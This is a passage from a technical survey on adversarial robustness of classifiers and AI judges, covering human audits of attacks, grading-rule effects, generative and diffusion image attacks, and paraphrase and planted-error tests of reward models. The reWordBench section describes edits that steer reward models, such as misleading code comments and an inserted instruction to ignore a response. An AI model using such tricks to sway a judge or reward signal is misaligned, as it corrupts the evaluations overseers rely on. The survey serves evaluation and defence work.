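None of the attacks came close to passing. Natural Color Fool, which fooled the classifier most often, was also the easiest for people to spot, because it spread strong, unrealistic colours over the whole picture. cAdv left patches of odd colour, and SemanticAdv added a greyish tint. Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack smoothed textures unnaturally and garbled any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

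The classifier's training may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than an ordinary classifier would have required. The participants also rated only whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed, so the study does not show whether the pictures kept their labels. For a judge of written answers, whether the label stays the same usually matters more than whether the change is noticeable.

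Each panel cost about £215. Fazlija and colleagues tried replacing the panels with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which would cost at most about $5 per attack. It flagged 95% of Natural Color Fool's pictures as modified but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect.

### Audits of text attacks

Research on text attacks had a more basic problem, because many of the altered texts no longer deserved their original labels. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, two people per task read 100 altered sentences and judged, among other things, whether each was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that readers may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 as the minimum.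 TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an earlier program called GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

Adding a grammar checker and much stricter similarity limits, tuned to human ratings, made the TextFooler attack far less successful. Its success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The strict limits probably also discard some valid attacks, so the lower figures may understate how vulnerable the classifiers are.

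The audit also found that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because its rules about what counted as a synonym were looser. Under equal limits, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built a benchmark from several such attacks. Five people labelled each candidate, which was kept only if at least four agreed on the original label. According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The paper's detailed breakdown gives a lower figure. Automatic filters first removed 60% to 80% of the examples, often because they fooled one model but not others, which doesn't make an example invalid. People then rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, with 30% to 40% failing for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

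Later audits found smaller but substantial shares. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, including reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. An evaluator who relabels only the altered reviews would attribute all 28 points to the attacks. Results also varied widely between attacks. Participants chose the original label 87.5% of the time for one attack and 55.4% of the time, close to guessing, for two others.

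More recent work sometimes uses a language model to check the labels. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check five attacks on film reviews. GPT-4o's labels matched the originals for 61% to 66% of the altered texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. This drop is hard to interpret because the attacks may have changed the correct labels or fooled GPT-4o as well.

### When graders disagree

Some disagreements between graders come from mistakes that a second look can correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on one grade for each solution. Discussion suits proofs better than a majority vote does, because one grader who can point to a real gap should outweigh two who missed it.

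Discussion cannot resolve other disagreements, because more than one verdict is reasonable. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on its cultural context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or have to choose between two verdicts they find reasonable. Letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable avoids the third problem.

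Ignoring ambiguity can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The model that scored highest on agreement with a single label per item, which is the usual method, performed 34% worse than the model they chose after allowing for ambiguity.

When graders disagree, an evaluator has to decide how to turn their votes into a result, and that choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. Suppose an attacker submits one answer to each of 100 questions, and five people grade each answer.

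| Graders who call the answer wrong | Answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 70 | 7 |
| 3 of 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 6 |

The same verdicts then give five different accuracies.

| Rule | False acceptances | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count an answer as wrong only if all five graders do | 7 of 100 | 93% |
| Exclude answers with split votes | 7 of 70 | 90% |
| Graded labels: count each accepted answer by the share of graders who call it wrong | 7 + 4.8 + 2.4 = 14.2 of 100 | 85.8% |
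| Follow the majority | 15 of 100 | 85% |
| Count an answer as wrong if any grader does | 21 of 100 | 79% |

Requiring unanimity resolves every disagreement among graders in the judge's favor. This suits a claim that a judge is definitely broken, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but it makes a weak judge look safer. Excluding disputed answers removes the ones on which this judge did worst. Following the majority treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Graded labels keep the uncertainty in the result, but they still can't distinguish a careless grader from one who reasonably disagrees. The strictest rule fits tasks where a single flaw makes the answer wrong, provided that someone confirms the flaw is real.

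The choice between requiring unanimity and taking a majority vote also arises with panels of language models. For AI-written proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimous approval let fewer wrong proofs through, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct ones.

### What a 5% label error can do

Even a 5% error rate, as for the olympiad graders, can greatly distort a judge's measured adversarial accuracy. If a policy writes ten correct answers to each of 500 questions, a perfect judge accepts all 5,000, and its true adversarial accuracy is 100%. If the graders wrongly mark a random 5% of the answers as incorrect, 250 of those acceptances appear false. The chance that none of a question's ten answers is mislabeled is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the measured adversarial accuracy is 60%. With 50 answers per question, it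 would be 8%. Label errors alone therefore make measured accuracy fall as the search budget grows, just as a successful attack would.

The same error rate can also hide the judge's errors. Suppose the attacker submits one wrong answer to each of the 500 questions and the judge accepts 25 of them, for a true accuracy of 95%. Graders who miss 5% of the wrong answers at random would miss about one of those 25, which hardly matters. If they miss exactly the 25 that the judge accepted, the measured accuracy is 100%. Selected answers make this overlap more likely, because both the judge and the graders can miss a well-disguised flaw.

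If the label errors are random, the evaluator can correct for them. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the average reward from a checker that errs in both directions, and the same reasoning applies to labels:

share labelled wrong = e₁ + (1 − e₁ − e₂) × share truly wrong

Here e₁ is the share of correct answers that the graders call wrong, and e₂ is the share of wrong answers that they call correct. If both are 5% and 2% of the answers a judge accepts are wrong, the measured error rate is 6.8%. Retraining that halved the true rate to 1% would lower the measured rate only to 5.9%. The correction fails when the graders' errors depend on the answer, as they do when the judge and the graders miss the same flaws.

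A more reliable remedy is to grade the apparent false acceptances again. In the first example, an independent second grader with the same error rate would confirm only about 12 of the 250, which raises the measured accuracy from 60% to about 98%. But regrading only these cases can never lower the measured accuracy, so the evaluator should also regrade a random sample of the accepted answers that the first grader called correct.

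Random checks also make it safer to use language models for most of the labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model labels with human labels on randomly chosen items. Its estimates remained valid even in a test where all the models failed on the same items, about 8% of the total, because their validity depends on the random choice of items and not on the models' accuracy. Less accurate models only increase the number of human labels needed. The target in its experiments was between 500 and 1,500 human labels. The method treats these labels as the truth, so it can't detect a flaw that the human labellers also miss.

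## Building attacks on image classifiers with generative models and semantic edits

Researchers developed most unrestricted attacks for images first. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) finds far more work on images than on text, and notes that text researchers are now borrowing the image methods. Image classifiers also show most clearly what a distance-based defence misses, because many have a measured or proven accuracy inside an epsilon-ball to compare with their accuracy outside it.

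### Searching a generator for mistakes

An attacker making new pictures needs a source of pictures whose correct label is known in advance. Song and colleagues built one from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator g turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real ones. In their version, the generator also receives a class label, and a third network, the auxiliary classifier, is used to train it to draw that class. The picture g(z, 3) should therefore show a 3 for any z, while z controls features such as the slant of the strokes. The latent space is the set of all latent codes.

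Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people read as a 3 and the classifier f reads as an 8. The search starts from a random code z⁰ and adjusts z step by step to reduce a loss with three terms:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- **L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))** is small when the classifier under attack is confident that the picture shows an 8.
- **L₁ = average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)** is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its starting value. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time.
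- **L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))** is small when the auxiliary classifier c still recognises a 3.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Suppose λ₂ = 1 and two candidate codes are close enough to the start that L₁ is zero. With the first, f has a confidence of 0.90 in "8" and c has 0.05 in "3", for a loss of 0.11 + 3.00 = 3.11. With the second, f has 0.70 in "8" and c has 0.90 in "3", for a loss of 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47. The search selects the second because its loss is lower, although it fools f less thoroughly. The first has probably turned into an 8, which would explain c's low confidence in "3".

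L₂ helps only if c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues assumed this but could not guarantee it, so they had five online workers label each picture and took the majority vote. Workers could click "N/A" if a picture showed no clear digit. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

They first attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, making 1,000 pictures of each digit for each classifier. Every picture fooled the classifier by design, but it counted as valid only if the workers saw the intended digit. That was true of 86.6% of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The rates were lowest for pictures of a 1, at 48% and 57%. These percentages don't measure adversarial accuracy because they leave out how much searching each picture took.

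They then attacked classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes, this time choosing the wrong label in advance. An attack succeeded only if the classifier assigned that wrong label and the workers assigned the intended one.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Success of small pixel changes | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
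| Robust network, photographed house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Robust network, faces labelled female or male | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two attacks had different tasks, because the pixel attack could aim for any wrong label but had to stay near a test picture. Even so, a low success rate for the pixel attack did not indicate that the classifier was safe from the generator attack.

The generated pictures were much less effective against classifiers they had not been made for. Song and colleagues gave the valid MNIST pictures to five other classifiers, which labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. An evaluator who reuses adversarial examples made for another judge can therefore overestimate the robustness of the judge being tested, and should run the search against that judge instead.

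### What a norm certificate leaves out

The stronger of the two certified classifiers had certificates for 94.2% of the MNIST test digits at an L-infinity distance of 0.1. For each certified digit x with label y, the proof establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.1

The proof guarantees that the classifier will label any generated 3 within 0.1 of a certified 3 as "3". Any generated 3 that fools the classifier must therefore be more than 0.1 away from every certified 3, where the proof doesn't apply. Song and colleagues point out that their attack doesn't break the defence, because it uses a different threat model.

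Most new handwriting falls outside the certified balls. If one person's 3 has ink where another's has blank paper, the pixels there differ by almost 1, about ten times the certified distance. A better proof can't enlarge the balls enough to cover such differences, because at a distance of 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The balls around a 3 and an 8 would then both contain the same grey square. The classifier gives that square only one label, so it can't have valid certificates of that size for both digits.

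The 94.2% figure is also an average over test digits chosen independently of the classifier. A fresh sample of digits from the same source would probably have a similar share of certificates, but a search can focus on the kinds of digit that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier may even have a certificate around a generated picture that it misclassifies, which guarantees that it will keep giving the wrong answer under small changes.

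The same is true of a judge of text. A proof that no listed synonym swap changes its verdict on a set of graded answers would be valid and useful, but it would not cover any answers that a policy generates from scratch.

### Rotating, recolouring and selecting photographs

Semantic edits start from real photographs instead of generated pictures. The table shows what each attack holds fixed and what it searches over. "Robust" here means trained to resist small pixel changes.

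| Attack | Held fixed | Searched | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | The picture's content | One angle and two distances | Accuracy falls from 93% to 3% | Accuracy falls from 80% to 6% |
| Hue and saturation | The brightness of every pixel | One hue shift and one saturation shift | Accuracy falls from 94% to 6% | Accuracy falls from 87% to 8% |
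| Recolouring | Lightness, and a network that colours grey pictures | Colour hints and their positions | Attack succeeds on over 99% | 10% to 19% of reused pictures succeed |
| Texture | The photograph that supplies the texture | The pixels | Attack succeeds on 98% to 100% | 2% to 7% of reused pictures succeed |
| Selection | Every photograph | Which photographs to keep | 2% accuracy | 2% accuracy |

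The first two rows give results on CIFAR-10 and the others on ImageNet photographs.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. Each attack is set by only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every picture. Training against pixel changes gave little protection on CIFAR-10 and increased vulnerability on MNIST, where the grid reduced an ordinary network to 26% accuracy and one trained against pixel changes to 1%. Accuracy still fell sharply when they gave the pictures wide black borders so that no part of the original was cut off.

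The measured accuracy depended heavily on the search method. On CIFAR-10, an attack that followed the classifier's gradient for 200 steps left the ordinary network with 63% accuracy. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst reduced accuracy to 20%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 3%. The gradient shows which small adjustment increases the error most, but the error rises and falls irregularly as the picture turns, so the gradient attack gets stuck. An evaluator who used only that attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

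In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) separated each picture's colours from its brightness, then shifted every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another. Their program tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with small changes in saturation. More than 14% of the pictures fooled an ordinary network on the first try. The altered pictures kept their original labels, based on evidence that people name objects by shape more than colour. This assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but it would fail for a classifier that sorts ripe fruit from unripe.

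Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, recoloured photographs with a network trained to colour greyscale images. This network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions, and fills in the rest. The attack adjusts the hints until the classifier gives the wrong label. To keep the result realistic, it takes its starting hints from regions whose colour is predictable, such as a grey road, and leaves more freedom for objects that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. When the attack was allowed to change the colouring network itself instead, the colours became unrealistic. In one image, the road turned blue and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a freshwater fish, which suggests that it may have learned to associate blue with fish.

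Their texture attack alters the photograph until its texture statistics resemble those of a picture from the wrong class. It uses a picture whose representation in the network is already similar to the photograph's, which makes the change less noticeable.

The low success rates in these two rows may understate how vulnerable the robust classifier is, because Bhattad and colleagues made the pictures to fool an ordinary network and then tried them on the robust one. When Fazlija and colleagues aimed the same recolouring attack directly at a robust network, it succeeded 31% of the time.

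### Photographs that nobody altered

The last row of the table involves no editing at all. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected ordinary photographs that classifiers misread and published 7,500 of them as ImageNet-A. Their work on dragonflies shows how much selection this took:

1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of a nature website had labelled as dragonflies.
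2. Two ResNet-50 networks, a standard design, looked at ten crops of each photograph. The program discarded it if either network got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. A second filter limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452.
4. The researchers picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal pictures from these 200 classes right. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of ImageNet-A right, and training against pixel changes lowered this to 1.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. These results are now dated, and the best network they tested, an early vision transformer, reached 28% by about 2021.

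An accuracy of 2% understates how well classifiers recognise dragonflies in general, since the filter removed 89% of the photographs at the second step. It does show that anyone with enough candidate photographs can easily collect errors. The selected photographs also fooled networks that weren't used in the filtering, including ones with quite different designs, whereas most of Song and colleagues' generated digits didn't fool other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the photographs fool different networks because those networks share flaws, such as relying on a background of snow to recognise a shovel.

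This is the image attack most similar to what a policy's training or best-of-n selection does to a judge. It is Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack on a large scale, and it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

### How diffusion models changed the method

Generative adversarial networks worked well on digits and faces but poorly on varied photographs. Since about 2023, attackers have mostly used diffusion models instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The attacker can intervene at many of these steps, and the later steps tend to smooth each change into a natural-looking picture.

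One approach is to push the picture towards the wrong label after every step. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, tell the diffusion model to draw the correct class y. After each denoising step has produced a picture x̄, they adjust it:

x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log f(wrong label | x̄)

The last factor is the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's confidence in the wrong label rises fastest. The number s sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ² shrinks it as the noise decreases. The diffusion model keeps moving the picture towards class y while the adjustment moves the classifier's answer away from it, much as L₂ and L₀ do in Song and colleagues' loss. On ImageNet, the method fooled its target, a ResNet-50, 97.6% of the time, and the same pictures fooled nine other classifiers 51% of the time on average.

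Cleaning each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 19 percentage points and an ordinary pixel attack's by 51. This defence removes patterns that don't belong in natural pictures, and an attack built into the denoising process leaves fewer of them.

Another approach starts from a real photograph. The attacker runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the model would reproduce the photograph, then searches for slightly different noise that produces a picture the classifier mislabels. The distance limit applies to the noise, and a small change in the noise may alter an object's shape or background. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes only the compressed code that many diffusion models use to represent a picture, without running the denoising steps.

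Small changes to the noise can also turn the photograph into something else. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found that optimizing for resemblance and attack success together led to reward hacking, where the search raised attack success by making the picture less like the photograph. They therefore first trained the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph even from disturbed noise, then searched for noise that fooled a stand-in classifier. With a ResNet-50 as the stand-in, the pictures fooled nine other classifiers 88% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier diffusion attack.

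*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these attacks, which uses only the probabilities that the classifier returns and needs neither access to its gradients nor a stand-in. During the last five denoising steps, the paper's most effective method adds small random patterns to the picture's compressed code, checks whether each one raises or lowers the probability of a wrong label, and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient.

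| Attacker | Average accuracy of eleven classifiers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.4% |
| Best attack with a stand-in classifier | 17.7% |
| Up to 360 queries per picture | 21.3% |
| Up to 720 queries per picture | 12.1% |
| Up to 725 queries, with steering towards the runner-up label | 6.1% |

The last row shows why labels need checking. Steering towards the classifier's second choice makes the attack stronger, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can add features of that class to the picture. A person might then agree with the classifier. The main results of all three diffusion studies rely on automatic measures of image quality, so some of their reported successes may be pictures whose correct label has changed. Human raters also easily spotted the diffusion attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested.

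How well classifiers resist these attacks depends heavily on how they were trained. Chen and colleagues' attack, using up to 720 queries, reduced the accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 83% to 10%, slightly below the average for ordinary classifiers. Jiang and colleagues' pictures fooled twelve defended classifiers 70% of the time on average, but fooled the most resistant, a robustly trained vision transformer, only 42% of the time. In Fazlija and colleagues' tests, three diffusion attacks aimed directly at a robust ResNet-50 succeeded between 8% and 45% of the time. Strong training against pixel changes seems to help somewhat against diffusion attacks, though far less than against the changes it was designed for.

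All fifteen classifiers in the 2026 study date from 2022 or earlier. The main results of the 2025 papers are also for research classifiers trained on ImageNet, so none of these figures applies directly to the large vision-language models that would grade a screenshot or a photographed worksheet today.

### From pictures to written answers

Searching among plausible outputs carries over well to judges of text. A language model replaces the image generator, the question replaces the class label, and the random choices made while sampling replace the latent code. The judge's score guides the search, as L₀ does for images. An evaluator also needs an equivalent of L₁ to keep the search from returning the same wrong answer repeatedly.

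The attacker has less control over the correct verdict on a generated solution than over the label of a generated image. An image generator prompted to draw a 3 usually draws one, so the attacker can be fairly confident of the label before anyone checks the image. A language model prompted to write a wrong solution may accidentally write a correct one, and one prompted to solve the problem may get it right or wrong. Even with images, people rejected more than a tenth of those made to fool the certified classifiers.

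Gradient methods for attacking image classifiers carry over poorly to text. Changing a pixel's brightness by a thousandth slightly changes the classifier's confidence, so an attacker can follow the gradient. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't move "seven" slightly toward "eight". An attacker with access to the judge's weights can follow a gradient through the embeddings instead, but the resulting embeddings may not match any real text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes a possible way around this, in which a text diffusion model works on embeddings and the attacker optimizes the judge's score during denoising. The result still has to be converted into words, and the judge may score those words differently.

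Random patterns like those Chen and colleagues use also need an input that can change by small amounts, but methods that only compare finished candidates don't. Engstrom and colleagues' ten random tries, Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shifts and the first filter for ImageNet-A all submit complete inputs and keep the ones the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can do the same with written answers, even if the judge returns only "accept" or "reject".

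## Building attacks in text: paraphrases, planted errors and empty answers

The easiest way to attack a judge of text is to prepare test answers before seeing any of its verdicts. The verdict should stay the same when the evaluator rewords an answer without changing its content, and it should change when the evaluator plants an error in a correct answer. The judge should reject an answer that has no content. The correct verdict follows from how the evaluator made each answer, but someone still has to check the paraphrases and planted errors, because an edit may not have the intended effect.

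### Paraphrases: the verdict should stay

The first attacks of this kind swapped single words for synonyms, as TextFooler did. Others kept most of the words and changed the grammar, for example by moving a clause to the front of a sentence. Both kinds targeted small text classifiers, and later audits found that the edits often changed the text's correct label as well as the classifier's output.

Evaluators now usually ask a language model to reword the whole text, so checking that the meaning hasn't changed is just as important. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asks its annotators whether any possible evidence could support the original claim but not the new one, or the reverse. Changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" fails this test because the new wording allows a wider range of results.

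*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model is right if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Comparing two scores helps with edits that aren't quite neutral. For example, quotation marks around an answer may make its style slightly worse, which could justify a lower score, but if both responses get them, the better one should still score higher.

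Nine of the transformations use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate noise that might occur in real inputs, including paraphrases by a language model, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, maths or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the best public reward models as of December 2024: seven that output a score and three language models that pick the better response.

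| Change | Accuracy before, across the ten models | Accuracy after | Models below 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 71% to 93% | 69% to 92% | 0 |
| The better response copied above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 71% to 95% | 44% to 87% | 1 |
| The two maths solutions swap the format of their final answers | 55% to 98% | 53% to 95% | 0 |
| The comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 70% to 99% | 60% to 99% | 0 |
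| "Bad" after every line of the better program, "good" after every line of the worse | 70% to 99% | 10% to 63% | 8 |
| Each program followed by a copy of the other, which never runs | 70% to 99% | 13% to 81% | 7 |

Plain paraphrasing caused smaller but substantial losses. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 82% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand, so some of these losses may come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

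An attacker could exploit such a weakness through comments, which don't affect what a program does. Most of the models were still accurate when both programs carried the same comment. When the comments contradicted the quality of the code, eight of the ten models preferred the worse program more often than not. Their accuracy was then below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the attacker's edit was steering the verdict.

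Accuracy on the original items was a poor guide to which model would be most accurate on the transformed ones. Of the seven scoring models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. Looking only at which response won may also understate the problem, since some edits changed the scores a lot without changing the winner. Such score changes matter when a judge accepts every response above a cut-off, or when its scores are used directly as rewards in training.

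Ordinary rewording doesn't hurt every judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 could find the step where a piece of work went wrong. Another language model reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. The margins of error rule out a loss of more than about three points for either judge. Verdicts can still change in ways that cancel out in the overall accuracy, so an evaluator should also count how many changed.

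Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical inputs, so a paraphrase test needs a control in which the judge sees the same text twice. If 4% of verdicts change between identical inputs and 7% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about three points. *JudgeSense* (2026) used this kind of control with 25 judges, but reworded the judge's instructions instead of the answers. In almost every case, agreement fell by more than repetition alone could explain. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" in a safety policy changed a Claude Haiku verdict from unsafe to safe. An attacker doesn't normally control the judge's instructions, but these results mean a judge's measured accuracy may not hold after a developer edits the prompt.

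### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Let R(x, y) be the score for response y to prompt x, s the score that human raters gave, and ỹ a paraphrase of y. Training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term rewards agreement with the raters, and the second penalises any gap between the two scores. Here α is 10. If the raters and the model both give a response 4, but the model gives its paraphrase 3, the loss is 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. Adding the paraphrase to the training data as another response worth 4 would instead give a loss of 1.

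| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training: original items | Ordinary training: transformed items | Equal-score training: original items | Equal-score training: transformed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The gap in accuracy between original and transformed items narrowed in all four parts, including for transformations quite unlike paraphrasing. On safety, though, it narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the original items than on the transformed ones. The new model was therefore more consistent on safety but less accurate, and an evaluator who reports only this gap would count the change as an improvement.

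In a practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses. A language model acting as judge preferred the equal-score model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. This is encouraging, although that judge could have weaknesses of its own.

None of the transformations in reWordBench should change which response ranks higher, so the benchmark can't show whether training the model to score paraphrases equally also taught it to overlook small but real errors. That happened when researchers trained BERT to withstand synonym substitutions.

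Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for both properties. A language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. The training data also includes pairs of answers placed under an unrelated question, where neither is useful, and the reward model learns to score these about equally. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and also improved robustness on reWordBench.

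### Planted errors: the verdict should change

To test whether a judge detects a real difference, an evaluator can take a correct answer and make a small edit that makes it wrong. For example, the original might contain "48 + 24 = 72, so she sold 72 clips", and the edited copy "48 + 24 = 82, so she sold 82 clips". The two share nearly all their wording and style, so a judge that relies on wording or style will give both the same verdict. Researchers in language processing call a test item and its edited versions a contrast set, a term from Gardner and colleagues (2020).

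It helps to count a pair as right only if the judge gets both answers right. A judge that goes by style alone gets exactly one answer in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% over single answers and 0% over pairs. Suppose another judge accepts 90 of 100 correct solutions and 50 of their spoiled copies. Its accuracy over all 200 answers is 70%, but it gets at most 50 pairs right, because it rejected only 50 of the copies.

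A planted error's value as a test depends on how hard the error is to notice. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing LLM judges, rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure. It also makes paraphrases and formatting changes, which should not change the verdict. Automatic rewriting is quick, but a judge that catches clear violations may still miss a subtle gap in an argument.

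*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, published in October 2026, used much subtler errors. The researchers started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose mark scheme awards up to seven points per problem. They matched each part of a solution to the points it earns, picked a target grade at random, and planted errors in the parts that would bring the solution down to that grade. An error in a fundamental step could also lose points for later steps. About a third of the planted errors were logical gaps and almost a quarter were misapplied theorems. Others included mistaken constructions and calculation errors.

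Building the errors around the mark scheme lets the evaluator test whether a judge can both notice a flaw and decide how much of the proof it ruins. The two experts who graded the 48 finished proofs initially agreed exactly on 58% of them and to within one point on 85%.

The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one four-point difference counts as much as sixteen one-point differences. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The study took 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable automated grading, and none of the 20 models reached it, even with the reference solution and mark scheme. Without them, the best result was 0.53.

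The table gives average results for single gradings by six of the models.

| Judge | Agreement with experts, given solution and mark scheme | Agreement without them | Average error in grade, given solution and mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.1 points too high |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.9 too high |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.9 too high |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.4 too high |
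| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning before it answers | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.6 too low |

Given the mark scheme, 18 of the 20 models graded too generously on average, which is the more dangerous direction for a judge used in training. This is possibly because each flawed proof was a damaged copy of the reference solution, so the two looked very similar side by side. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered without reasoning first, it graded 2.1 points too high with the extra material and 2.5 points too low without it. A judge's leniency therefore depends on what else is in its prompt, so a test should supply the same material the judge will have in use.

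Grading each proof 16 times and taking the most common grade helped only a little. A more elaborate method worked better for some models. The model argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the arguments are, spending more effort on the promising grades. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's to 0.57, but it requires a reference solution.

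The sample is small, and all six problems are public, so some models may have seen them in training. The newest models tested, the DeepSeek-V4 family, date from April 2026. To get a false-positive rate rather than agreement, an evaluator would have to choose a passing grade, such as 6 out of 7, and count how many proofs below it the judge passes.

### Planting errors automatically

Damaging proofs by hand is slow, so the researchers built a generator called TROJAN. It gives a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in this study) a problem, its reference solution, the mark scheme and the number of points to award for each part. The model closely paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and plants errors in the rest. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks whether the errors match the intended grade and suggests revisions. The process ends when the proof passes two checks in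 a row, or after five rounds.

The generator produced 200 flawed proofs from four competitions. Experts graded 50 of them, and their grades were within one point of the intended grade for 83%. The labels are accurate enough to compare judges on average, but an individual label may be off by several points, so people should check any proof that decides an important result.

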